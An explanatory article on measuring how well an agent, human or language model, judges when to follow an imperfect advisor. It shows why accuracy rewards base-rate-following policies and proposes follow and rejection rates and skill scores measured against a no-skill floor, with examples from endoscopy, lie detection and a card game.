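# Measuring whether an agent has learned when to trust an advisor: why accuracy rewards following the base rate, and which metrics correct for it

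## The decision to trust an advisor and its possible outcomes

An agent that takes advice from an imperfect advisor must repeatedly decide whether to follow the advisor or keep its own answer. Either one can be a person or a machine. Psychologists have studied this decision in people since at least the 1980s using the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) answers a question, hears the advisor's opinion and then gives a final answer. Language models now face the same decision because they work with people, tools and other models. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), a model that accepts unreliable work passes the errors on, and one that checks everything loses the benefit of having help.

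Accuracy is the share of an agent's decisions that end in the right answer, so it weights each kind of case by how often that case occurs. If an advisor is nearly always right, an agent that follows it blindly will score well even if it cannot tell bad advice from good. Whether an agent has learned when to trust the advisor therefore has to be measured separately from how often it ends up right.

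### A single step

In each step, the agent forms an answer, sees the advisor's answer, and commits to one of the two. The trust decision is the agent's choice between following the advisor and keeping its own answer.

"Trust" here means an action by the agent. Researchers who study people mostly call this action reliance and reserve "trust" for an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust the bank's advisor and still decide that following the advice is best, or may trust the advisor in general but turn down one recommendation. An observer can record the choice without knowing the attitude, which is a large part of the reason to define trust as an action when the agent is a program.

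A doctor using a diagnostic program is an example of an agent with an advisor. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists viewed 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet lining that can turn into cancer, and judged whether each showed a dangerous change. They did this both without the program and with its output on the screen, some in that order and some in reverse. The unaided diagnosis is the agent's own answer, the program's output is the advice, and the diagnosis with the program is the answer the doctor commits to.

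A language model's advisor may be a tool or a second model. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) had models answer 542 factual questions from memory, then answer them again with a result from a lookup tool. The researchers wrote the tool's results themselves, some right and some wrong, so they knew in advance whether the model should follow each one. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) showed a model's answer to each of 327 questions to 17 challengers. For each challenger, they graded the model's first answer, the challenger's answer, and the model's final answer.

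The advisor's reliability, r, is the probability that its answer is right. The agent's own accuracy, a, is the probability that the agent's answer before advice is right. Roser and colleagues' breakdown of the endoscopy trial covers 1,034 decisions. The doctors' unaided diagnosis was right in 710 of them and the program's was right in 880, so a is about 0.69 and r is about 0.85.

On many steps, the agent and the advisor give the same answer. The trust decision changes nothing on these agreement steps, and Schemmer and colleagues leave them out of their measures. If a person gives the same answer before and after matching advice, we can't tell whose judgment the person relied on. If the final answer differs from both, "reliance" is probably the wrong word. This happened in 16 of the 724 endoscopy decisions where the doctor and the program had initially agreed. The agent's answer before advice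 must therefore be recorded. Otherwise, when a right answer follows right advice, we can't tell whether the agent judged the advisor well or already knew the answer.

The remaining steps are disagreement steps, where the two answers differ and the trust decision determines the outcome. These steps are common. For example, the doctor and the program disagreed in 310 of the 1,034 endoscopy decisions. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases in which language models used tools to work on mathematics problems. In 40 to 60% of the cases that ended in a wrong answer, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output. The model went with its own reasoning in more than half of the conflicts. We cannot tell from such a figure alone whether the model judged well, without knowing which of the two was right in each conflict.

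### Four outcomes and two rates

If a question has only two possible answers, exactly one party is right on a disagreement step, and the step has four possible outcomes. The table shows each outcome with its count from the endoscopy trial.

| Disagreement step | Agent follows the advisor | Agent keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, own answer wrong | Right advice followed: ends right (86) | Right advice rejected: ends wrong (154) |
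| Advice wrong, own answer right | Wrong advice followed: ends wrong (20) | Wrong advice rejected: ends right (50) |

Each row gives one rate. The follow rate on right advice, h, is the share of disagreement steps with right advice on which the agent follows it. The rejection rate on wrong advice, s, is the share of disagreement steps with wrong advice on which the agent keeps its own answer:

h = right advice followed / (right advice followed + right advice rejected)

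s = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

For the endoscopists, h is 86/240, or 0.36, and s is 50/70, or 0.71. When the program contradicted them, they kept most of their right diagnoses and most of their wrong ones.

A third quantity, the advisor's share q, is the proportion of disagreement steps on which the advisor is right. It does not depend on how the agent behaves. Here the doctor and the program disagreed 310 times and the program was right in 240 of them, so q is 0.77. The doctors sided with the program in about a third of these disagreements.

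Research on human reliance uses these two rates. Schemmer and colleagues call h "relative AI reliance" and s "relative self-reliance", and treat the pair as a point on a plane, with (1, 1) as an ideal that they expect hardly anyone to reach. They call rejecting right advice under-reliance and following wrong advice over-reliance. Research on language models uses the same two quantities under other names. Varlamov and colleagues measure "correct-tool following" (h) and "correct-answer retention" (s). Abbasloo and Cheng speak of yielding when the challenger is right and holding when it is wrong, and call the corresponding failures stubbornness and capitulation.

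Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice with objective metrics. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance, which is good uptake for measures that date from 2023. Accuracy of the final decision was still the most common metric, reported in 16 of the 22, and five studies reported accuracy on disagreement steps alone. More recently, Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, kept both reliance rates to explain how people's performance holds up when an AI gets worse. Liu wanted both because someone who rejects all advice looks resilient as long as the advice is wrong, but loses every benefit when it is right.

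Over-reliance also has an older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It covers every case in which both the advice and the final answer were wrong, even if the person had already made the same mistake as the program. In the endoscopy data, the program was wrong in 154 decisions and the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong in 99 of those, which gives an over-reliance rate of 64% under this definition. For the same doctors and videos, the rate on disagreement steps alone is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Everything below uses disagreement steps.

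Assuming only two possible answers is a simplification. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with four options, where a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Steps where both are wrong count towards accuracy on disagreement steps, but they are excluded from h and s, which only cover steps where one party is right. With more than two answers, the agent can also reject both the advice and its own initial answer. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians choose among three main diagnoses for each of 100 images. The clinicians' initial diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They rejected the program's diagnosis in 104 of these, and in 14 of the 104 they chose the diagnosis that neither they nor the program had proposed.

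The same study shows that an agent's own answer can change for reasons other than advice. The clinicians read the images unaided, then read them again with the program three months later. On the second reading, 46 correct diagnoses became wrong, and in 33 of those cases the program's diagnosis had matched the clinician's original one. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to clinicians reading the same image differently on different days. A longer gap between readings makes the earlier answer a less reliable measure of what the agent would have said without advice.

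### A running example

An example in which all the quantities are known makes it easier to compare scores. There are two possible answers, and the agent's own accuracy is 0.70. It meets advisors at four levels of reliability, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and takes 1,000 steps at each level. An advisor at 0.3 does worse than a coin toss, as might a tool that returns records from a badly outdated database.

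Let the errors also be independent, meaning that the advisor is as likely to be right when the agent is wrong as when the agent is right. Then the share of each kind of step is a product of two probabilities:

- both right: a × r
- both wrong: (1 − a) × (1 − r)
- advisor right, agent wrong: (1 − a) × r
- advisor wrong, agent right: a × (1 − r)

At a reliability of 0.9, for instance, the advisor is right and the agent wrong on 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the steps, or 270 in 1,000. The expected counts are:

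| Reliability (r) | Agree, both right | Agree, both wrong | Disagree, advisor right | Disagree, advisor wrong | Advisor's share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 630 | 30 | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 490 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 210 | 90 | 490 | 0.16 |

The last column may look odd at first. An advisor that is right half the time wins only 30% of the disagreements. The reason is that its opponent is right 70% of the time, so when the two clash the agent is the better bet. In general

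q = r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

and this exceeds one half when r(1 − a) is larger than a(1 − r), which simplifies to r > a. The advisor wins most disagreements only if it is more reliable than the agent is accurate. At 0.7 they are equally good and the disagreements split down the middle.

Some rates may also be based on very few cases. With the 0.9 advisor, only 7% of steps are disagreements in which the advice is wrong. A participant who works through 20 steps has nearly a one in four chance of never meeting such a case, which leaves s undefined. Liu therefore reports a person's rate only if that person had at least one opportunity of the relevant kind.

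Experimenters have used similar numbers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two boxes held more dots, and adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone would be right about 70.7% of the time. The advisors were recorded voices. Two of them were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's.

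Errors are unlikely to be independent outside the laboratory. If the endoscopists and their program had erred independently, we would expect them to be wrong together in about 48 of the 1,034 decisions and to disagree in about 381. They were wrong together in 84 and disagreed in 310, probably because some videos were hard for both. Shared errors leave fewer disagreement steps to learn from and change q, so the formula above holds only when errors are independent. Pescetelli and Yeung deliberately removed independence in their later experiments to see how doing so distorts people's trust. The running example assumes independence because that makes every count easy to check.

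Four agents go through these 4,000 steps. Each has an accuracy of 0.70 on its own and sees the same advice, so they differ only in their trust decisions.

The always-trust agent follows the advisor on every disagreement step, so its h is 1 and its s is 0. The never-trust agent always keeps its own answer, so its h is 0 and its s is 1.

The prior-matcher bases its choice on the current advisor's reliability level, taking whichever option is right more often at that level. It follows the advisor at 0.9 and keeps its own answer at 0.5 and 0.3. At 0.7 both options are right equally often, so its rule allows either. At any one level it follows all of the advice or none of it, regardless of the content of a particular piece of advice.

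The discriminator has an h of 0.75 and an s of 0.75 at every level, so it follows three quarters of the right advice it disagrees with and one quarter of the wrong advice. It makes many mistakes and ignores how reliable the advisor is overall, but it is the only one of the four that responds differently to right and wrong advice from the same advisor. Which score would show that only the discriminator can tell good advice from bad?

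## Why accuracy rewards the choice that is usually right

Per-step accuracy, the share of steps that end in the right answer, is poor at identifying the discriminator, though it is the score most people would try first. In the running example, the discriminator scores lower than an agent that always follows advice when the advisor is the most reliable one, and lower than an agent that never follows it when the advisor is the least reliable.

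### Accuracy over all steps

A formula for it follows from the shares of each kind of step in the running example. The steps on which both parties are right, a share ra, end right whatever the agent does. The r(1 − a) on which only the advisor is right end right with probability h, and the a(1 − r) on which only the agent is right end right with probability s. Adding these up gives

per-step accuracy = ra + r(1 − a)h + a(1 − r)s

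The agent controls h and s, but their weights depend only on how often each kind of case occurs. With the 0.9 advisor, the weights are 0.27 for h and 0.07 for s, so following right advice more often (raising h) increases accuracy almost four times as much as an equal improvement in rejecting wrong advice (raising s).

For the always-trust agent, h is 1 and s is 0, so the formula reduces to ra + r(1 − a), which equals r, the advisor's reliability. For the never-trust agent, it reduces to ra + a(1 − r), which equals a, the agent's own accuracy. Both agents get these scores without assessing the advice.

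| Reliability (r) | Always-trust | Never-trust | Prior-matcher | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.885 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.805 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.645 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.765 |

When the advisor's accuracy is 0.9, the discriminator scores lower than an agent that always trusts the advice. In 1,000 steps, it disagrees with 70 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 52.5 of them on average, or 75%. It also disagrees with 270 pieces of right advice and rejects 67.5 of those, or 25%. Fewer than half of its 120 rejections are therefore correct. Compared with always trusting, each correct rejection gains a right answer and each mistaken one loses a right answer, so the discriminator ends up 15 answers behind. An agent beats always-trust only if more than half of its rejections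 are correct, which is hard to achieve when wrong advice is rare.

The reverse happens at 0.3, where the discriminator follows 67.5 pieces of right advice and 122.5 of wrong advice, so never-trust beats it by 55 answers.

Accuracy also gives credit for right answers on agreement steps, where the trust decision doesn't affect the answer. With the 0.9 advisor, 630 of the discriminator's 885 right answers came from these steps. An agent that got every trust decision wrong would still score 0.63, and one that got every decision right would score 0.97. With the 0.3 advisor, the same two agents would score 0.21 and 0.79. A score of 0.75 therefore means that the agent got about 35% of its disagreements right with the 0.9 advisor and about 93% with the 0.3 advisor.

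### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, worked out how accuracy changes when people simply follow more of an AI's recommendations. In their set-up, a person sees a question with two possible answers together with the AI's recommendation. Because the person gives no answer before seeing the advice, the paper measures adherence, A, the share of all recommendations the person follows.

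Suppose the person can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They will then adhere to the same share of each. A recommendation is right with probability r, and going along with it is correct in those cases. Overriding it is correct in the remaining 1 − r. Hence

expected accuracy = Ar + (1 − A)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)A

Accuracy rises linearly with the rate of blind adherence, A, whenever the advisor beats chance (r > 0.5). If the advisor is right 70% of the time, following it blindly in 50% of cases gives an accuracy of 50%, following it in 70% of cases gives 58%, and always following it gives 70%. So if a designer adds an explanation to the AI's output and accuracy goes up from 58% to 70%, the explanation may only have persuaded people to stop overriding the AI, without helping them spot its mistakes.

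The line changes slightly for an agent that has its own answer to fall back on. If it blindly follows a share t of the advice it disagrees with, then h is t, s is 1 − t, and per-step accuracy becomes a + t(r − a). When this agent rejects advice, it keeps an answer that is right with probability a, whereas the person in Schoeffer and colleagues' setup is left with the opposite of the recommendation. Blind compliance therefore raises accuracy only if the advisor's reliability, r, is higher than the agent's own accuracy, a. An agent with an accuracy of 0.70 would become less accurate by following an advisor with a reliability of 0.60, even though that advisor beats chance.

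Both versions assume that an agent is as accurate after rejecting advice as it is without an advisor. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives an example where this is false. A user who is right 60% of the time when working alone is given an aid that is right 70% of the time. After rejecting the aid's advice, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The aided user is right 55% of the time, which is worse than the user or the aid alone. (Accepting half of the advice regardless of its quality would give this figure, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.) Accuracy measured in a session without advice can therefore overstate how accurate an agent is after it rejects advice.

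Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person's adherence and accuracy only loosely constrain each other. Suppose an advisor makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person adheres to seven. The person's accuracy is 100% if those are the seven right ones, but 40% if the three they override are all right. Similarly, a person with 70% accuracy could have adherence anywhere from 40% to 100% with this advisor.

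There is also a limit on how often a person can override the AI and still do better than it. Adherence has to be above 2r − 1, where r is the AI's accuracy. That threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. If only 10% of recommendations are wrong and a person overrides more than 20%, most of the overrides must reject correct recommendations, however good the person's judgement is.

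Their most useful example compares two imaginary interventions. At first, people follow 50% of an advisor's recommendations and can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The advisor is right 70% of the time, so their accuracy is 50%. Both interventions raise it to 60%. After the first, people follow 30% of recommendations, all of them right. After the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all right too. They therefore follow all of the wrong advice and about 86% of the right advice, which is worse than choosing at random which 10% to override. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would report that the two interventions work equally well.

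To tell such cases apart, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score that places a person's accuracy between the lowest and highest values possible at that person's adherence. The two groups here score 1 and 0, but the score still depends on how often people follow advice as well as how well they judge it. With the 70% advisor, a person who picks which recommendations to follow at random scores 0.7 when following 30% of them and 0.3 when following 70%.

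A real experiment produced the opposite case, in which behaviour changed but accuracy didn't. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2022) compared AI recommendations given alone, with a predicted outcome, and with an explanation based on the features of the case. With predicted outcomes, people overrode fewer of the wrong recommendations (29.1%) and followed more of the right ones (83.8%). The two changes offset each other, and the preliminary results showed no effect on accuracy, which averaged 66.1% over the three conditions.

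*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), the later journal version of Schoeffer and colleagues' framework, stresses the difference between how people rely on an AI and how good their decisions are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task and splits their shortfall into the part caused by relying on the AI too much or too little and the part caused by failing to tell cases apart.

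### Counting only disagreements

Agreement steps give unearned credit, so researchers often leave them out. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considered only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's, and counted how often people then accepted right and wrong advice. Some of its datasets had no first decisions, so for those it used a control group that had worked without the AI. The share of the control group who disagreed with the AI on a case was used to estimate how many people could have changed their decision, and the difference between the control group and the group with advice was used to estimate how many did. This is a sensible estimate for groups, but it can't show whether any one person changed their mind.

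Leaving out agreement steps takes away the free credit. It doesn't take away the base rate. The advisor is right on a share q of the disagreements, and there the agent ends right with probability h. On the remaining 1 − q it ends right with probability s. Hence

disagreement accuracy = qh + (1 − q)s

On disagreements, always trusting the advisor scores q and never trusting it scores 1 − q. The weights in disagreement accuracy depend on q, and so still depend on r and a, as the weights in per-step accuracy did. The odds that the advisor is right on a disagreement are its overall odds, r/(1 − r), multiplied by (1 − a)/a. For an agent with an accuracy of 0.70, the multiplier is 3/7, so odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 27 to 7. Restricting the measure to disagreements shifts the base rate further toward the agent as the agent's own accuracy rises.

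| Reliability (r) | Advisor's share (q) | Always-trust | Never-trust | Prior-matcher | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.750 |
| Average | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.563 | 0.710 | 0.750 |

Averaged over the four levels, the discriminator scores 0.75 and the prior-matcher 0.71. But the prior-matcher scores higher at the 0.9 and 0.3 levels, as before.

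This is no coincidence. If d is the share of steps that are disagreements, r(1 − a) + a(1 − r), then

per-step accuracy = ra + d × disagreement accuracy

Agents with the same answers before advice and the same advisor have the same ra and d. Dropping the agreement steps therefore widens the gaps between their scores without changing their order. With the 0.9 advisor, for example, the gap between the discriminator and never-trust grows from 0.185 to 0.544. The gap between the discriminator and always-trust also grows, from 0.015 to 0.044, but there always-trust is wrongly ahead.

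The averages can mislead too, because they depend on which advisors the experimenter picked. If the test had used only the 0.9 and 0.3 advisors, the prior-matcher would have averaged 0.82 and the discriminator 0.75. With only the two middle advisors, the prior-matcher would have averaged 0.60, even though the agents behave the same way in both tests. In general, an agent whose h and s are both 0.75 beats the better of always-trust and never-trust only when q is between 0.25 and 0.75. For this agent, that means an advisor with a reliability between about 0.44 and 0.88.

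When an advisor and an agent disagree, the more accurate of the two is usually right, so the better choice switches at the point where they are equally accurate (r = a). Accuracy can therefore reward opposite habits in two agents with the same advisor. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.7 is right in 61% of its disagreements with an agent whose own accuracy is 0.6, but in only 37% of its disagreements with an agent at 0.8. Blind trust would look like good judgement in the first agent, and blind distrust would in the second.

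In the endoscopy trial, the doctors' final diagnosis was right in 136 of the 310 disagreements with the program, or 44%, whereas following the program every time would have given 77%. That loss matters to patients, but the 44% figure does not show whether the doctors failed to recognise good advice or just favoured their own opinion too heavily.

### Shared errors, extra options and harder questions

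To allow for shared errors, let c be the share of steps on which both parties are wrong. The advisor alone is then right on 1 − a − c of the steps, the agent alone is right on 1 − r − c, and

q = (1 − a − c) / (2 − a − r − 2c)

The flip still comes at r = a, because c lowers both parts equally. Always trusting still scores r over all steps, and never trusting still scores a. But a higher c makes the disagreements more lopsided. With the 0.9 advisor, independence gives a c of 0.03 and a q of 0.79. If c rises to 0.06, q rises to 0.86. If c reaches 0.10, the agent shares every one of the advisor's errors, so the advisor is right in every disagreement. Shared errors strengthen the base rate among disagreements, so a blind agent scores higher on them. In the endoscopy data, independence would give a q of 0.72, but the actual value was 0.77.

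A quick check for shared errors is to compare how often two judges disagree with how often they would if their errors were independent. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) compared ten experts' choices on the same 200 pairs of band structures, which are plots of the energies that electrons can have in a material, with those of a computed score. If two experts depart from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at a rate of e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁), which is the expression for d above in terms of error rates. The actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. But an "error" here is a departure from the score, so the experts may have seen something the score leaves out. Likewise, in a test with a doubtful answer key, some apparent shared errors may be steps on which the agent and the advisor are both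 right.

With more than two options, the formula for per-step accuracy still holds as long as the agent commits to either its own answer or the advisor's, because if both are wrong, the step ends wrong whichever it picks. Disagreement accuracy needs a correction, since the agent and advisor can now disagree and both be wrong. Suppose there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. With the 0.3 advisor, both are wrong on 210 steps in 1,000, and on 140 of those they give different wrong answers, which raises the number of disagreements from 580 to 720. Even an agent that made every trust decision correctly would get only 580 of the 720 right, or 0.81, and never-trust would drop from 0.84 to 0.68. A three-option test and a five-option test therefore have different maximum scores, even with the same agent and advisor. Schoeffer and colleagues limit their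 framework to two options for the related reason that someone who overrides a wrong recommendation may still pick another wrong answer.

Selection is harder to correct for because agents of different strength disagree with the advisor on different questions, and a stronger agent's disagreements are often about harder ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, and the advisor is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. A weaker agent is right on 75% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and a stronger agent on 97% and 70%. If errors are independent within each group of questions, the weaker agent disagrees with the advisor on 275 easy and 485 hard questions, so 64% of its disagreements are on hard questions. The stronger agent disagrees on 77 easy and 440 hard questions, so 85% of its disagreements are on hard ones.

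Now suppose both agents are equally good at judging advice, with h and s both at 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. The weaker agent scores 0.71 on its disagreements and the stronger agent 0.64. The stronger agent looks like the worse judge of advice only because it already knew the answers to the easy questions. Reporting h and s separately would not fully solve this, because both rates are averages over the questions the agent disagreed on. In this example, h is 0.64 for the stronger agent and 0.73 for the weaker one.

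There is some evidence that disagreements tend to occur on unusual items. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well language models grade whether sources support the claims that cite them. On the items where the graders disagreed, the ranking of the models shifted, and no model reliably matched the human-adjudicated label. Those disagreements were among several graders rather than between an agent and its advisor, but I expect the same sort of ambiguous case to be common in both.

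One remedy is to make the agents equally accurate before they get any advice, as Pescetelli and Yeung did in their dot-counting task. Differences in trust between their participants are therefore unlikely to come from differences in skill. This is easy with dots but difficult with medical images or legal questions. Another remedy is to compare agents only on questions where their first answers were the same, but this discards data.

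### The veracity effect in lie detection

Psychologists who study lie detection encountered the base-rate problem well before anyone was testing AI advisors. In lie detection, a person decides whether to believe each message. Believing an honest message corresponds to following right advice, and disbelieving a lie corresponds to rejecting wrong advice. The only difference in structure is that the person normally has no answer of their own to fall back on.

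People are much better at recognizing truths than lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an average of 54%. The psychologist Timothy Levine, who documented the gap with Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack in 1999, calls it the veracity effect. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a page about his research, he attributes it to truth bias, a tendency to take messages as honest whether or not they are. He credits Park with the idea.

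In Park and Levine's probability model of the effect, overall accuracy is the accuracy for truths times the share of messages that are true, plus the accuracy for lies times the share that are lies. This has the same form as disagreement accuracy, with the share of honest messages in place of q. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, accuracy would be 54% when half of the messages are honest, 60% when nine in ten are, and 48% when one in ten is. A person who believed every message would score 50%, 90% and 10% on the same three tests, and so would beat the average human judge by 30 points when nine in ten messages are honest.

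In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. They varied the mix of truths and lies, and in all three experiments accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages. The effect was large, averaging 0.61 on the scale of a correlation, and it appeared whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

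Burgoon, in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, objected that the model describes the pattern without explaining it. She also argued that the experiments misapplied the model to interactive deception, and that her own interpersonal deception theory offers a rival explanation of the results. The first objection seems right to me. If people's accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies stay fixed, arithmetic guarantees that overall accuracy follows a straight line as the share of lies changes. The experiments tested whether the two rates do stay roughly fixed when the mix changes. They might not have, because a prior-matcher that noticed it was hearing mostly lies would start to disbelieve everything, and its overall accuracy would fall and then rise again as the share of lies grew.

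Making people suspicious doesn't help much either, at least in a balanced test. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarises earlier experiments in which suspicion lowered accuracy on truths and raised it on lies, and the two effects averaged out. A warning can therefore change what people believe without changing their overall accuracy, as in Jakubik and colleagues' experiment.

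The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested whether eight models could identify the deceptive reviews in a set of 200 hotel reviews, exactly half of which were deceptive. With a neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 54.5% of the time, which works out to 99 of the 100 truthful reviews and 10 of the 100 deceptive ones. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason step by step, correctly classified 75 truthful reviews and 59 deceptive ones, for an overall accuracy of 67%. o3 is clearly better on this test. But if nine in ten reviews had been truthful and each model had kept the same accuracy on each type of review, GPT-4.1 would have scored about 90% and o3 about 73%. The paper also cites an earlier result in which GPT-3.5 correctly classified 99.75% of truths and 1.05% of lies. Its overall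 accuracy on a balanced test was 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A model can also be biased toward answering "lie". Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and varied the share of lies, among other things. In one study, according to MSUToday (2025), the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. At those rates, it would score 79% on a test with nine-tenths lies, which could easily be mistaken for skill, but 26% on a test with nine-tenths truths.

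### Never challenging in a card game

The blind policy wins by a wide margin in one case from Huynh's work on the card game Coup. Each player holds face-down cards that represent roles, and may claim any role, truthfully or not, to take an action. Another player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) presents a program that estimates how likely a claim is to be true and recommends a challenge if the estimate falls below a threshold. The program advises a player, but here it is the agent, and the opponents' claims are what it has to believe or reject.

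Huynh ran 500 simulated games and measured the recommendations in two ways. Outcome accuracy is the share of decisions on which the recommendation matched the better choice in hindsight. Challenge F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recommended challenges that were correct) and recall (the share of false claims that the program challenged), so it is low if either one is low.

| Policy | Outcome accuracy | Challenge F1 |
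|---|---|---|
| CoupVisor's recommendations | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Never challenge | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Switching the program off raised accuracy by 25 points and removed all ability to catch a bluff. Huynh's explanation is that most claims in the simulator are true, so a policy that never challenges them is rarely wrong. He warns against reading the result as evidence that challenging is harmful.

The base rate is only part of the explanation, because CoupVisor was also a poor judge of claims. Among 2,670 claims that players had challenged in the simulated games, it recommended challenging 942 that were true and failed to recommend challenging 96 that were false. It put the probability of some true claims at around 10⁻³⁴, which Huynh attributes to multiplying the evidence from repeated claims without limit. A more careful program could in principle beat 0.82, but only if more than half of its challenges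 were correct, as with the discriminator's rejections.

A policy that never challenges scores poorly on F1, but F1 also depends on the base rate. CoupVisor's F1 was 0.56 against mostly aggressive opponents and 0.28 against mostly honest ones, while its outcome accuracy was almost the same in both groups (0.56 and 0.58). When few claims are false, there are few bluffs to catch, and a larger share of challenges hits honest players. Two F1 scores are therefore hard to compare unless the opponents bluffed about equally often.

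## What an agent with no insight into the advice would score

The Coup program's accuracy of 0.57 was hard to interpret until Huynh compared it with the 0.82 scored by a policy that never challenges. The same kind of comparison can make accuracy useful as a measure of trust. An experimenter calculates the best accuracy an agent could reach without judging the advice, called the no-skill floor, and reports how far above or below it the agent scored.

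### The best blind policy

A blind policy trusts with the same probability whether the advice is right or wrong. It might toss a coin, follow every third piece of advice, or follow all of it. If it follows a share t of the advice it disagrees with, we can expect

disagreement accuracy = qt + (1 − q)(1 − t) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)t

This is a straight line in t, so its highest point is at one end. If the advisor is right in most disagreements (q > 0.5), the best blind policy is to follow every time, which scores q. If the agent is right in most of them, the best is never to follow, which scores 1 − q. The floor on disagreement steps is therefore the larger of q and 1 − q. Over all steps, the line is a + t(r − a), so the floor is the larger of r and a.

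On disagreement steps, 50% is too low a baseline unless q is 0.5. Tossing a coin between the two answers scores 0.5 on these steps whoever the advisor is, but always following the 0.9 advisor scores 0.79. An agent that scores 0.70 therefore beats the coin toss but would have done better by following the advisor every time without reading the advice. Over all steps, 50% is even less suitable as a baseline. An agent that tossed a coin between its own answer and the 0.9 advisor's would score 0.80, because both are usually right.

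### Accuracy measured from the floor

Weather forecasters use the word "skill" for accuracy relative to an uninformed reference. The reason, according to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts, is that some forecasts are more accurate only because the weather was easier to predict. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula: the gain in accuracy over the reference, divided by the gain that a perfect forecast would make. With the no-skill floor as the reference, this becomes

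skill = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

An agent at the floor scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1. The results below are for the discriminator on the disagreement steps of the running example, with errors counted per 1,000 steps at each level.

| Reliability (r) | Floor | Discriminator's accuracy | Errors of the best blind policy | Errors of the discriminator | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
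| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 70 | 85 | −0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 210 | 105 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 150 | 125 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.845 | 0.750 | 90 | 145 | −0.61 |

Skill is the share of the best blind policy's errors that the agent eliminates. With the 0.7 advisor, the discriminator cuts errors from 210 to 105, so its skill is 0.5. With the 0.9 advisor, the best blind policy is to follow all the advice, which produces 70 errors. The discriminator makes 85, so its skill is −15/70, or −0.21.

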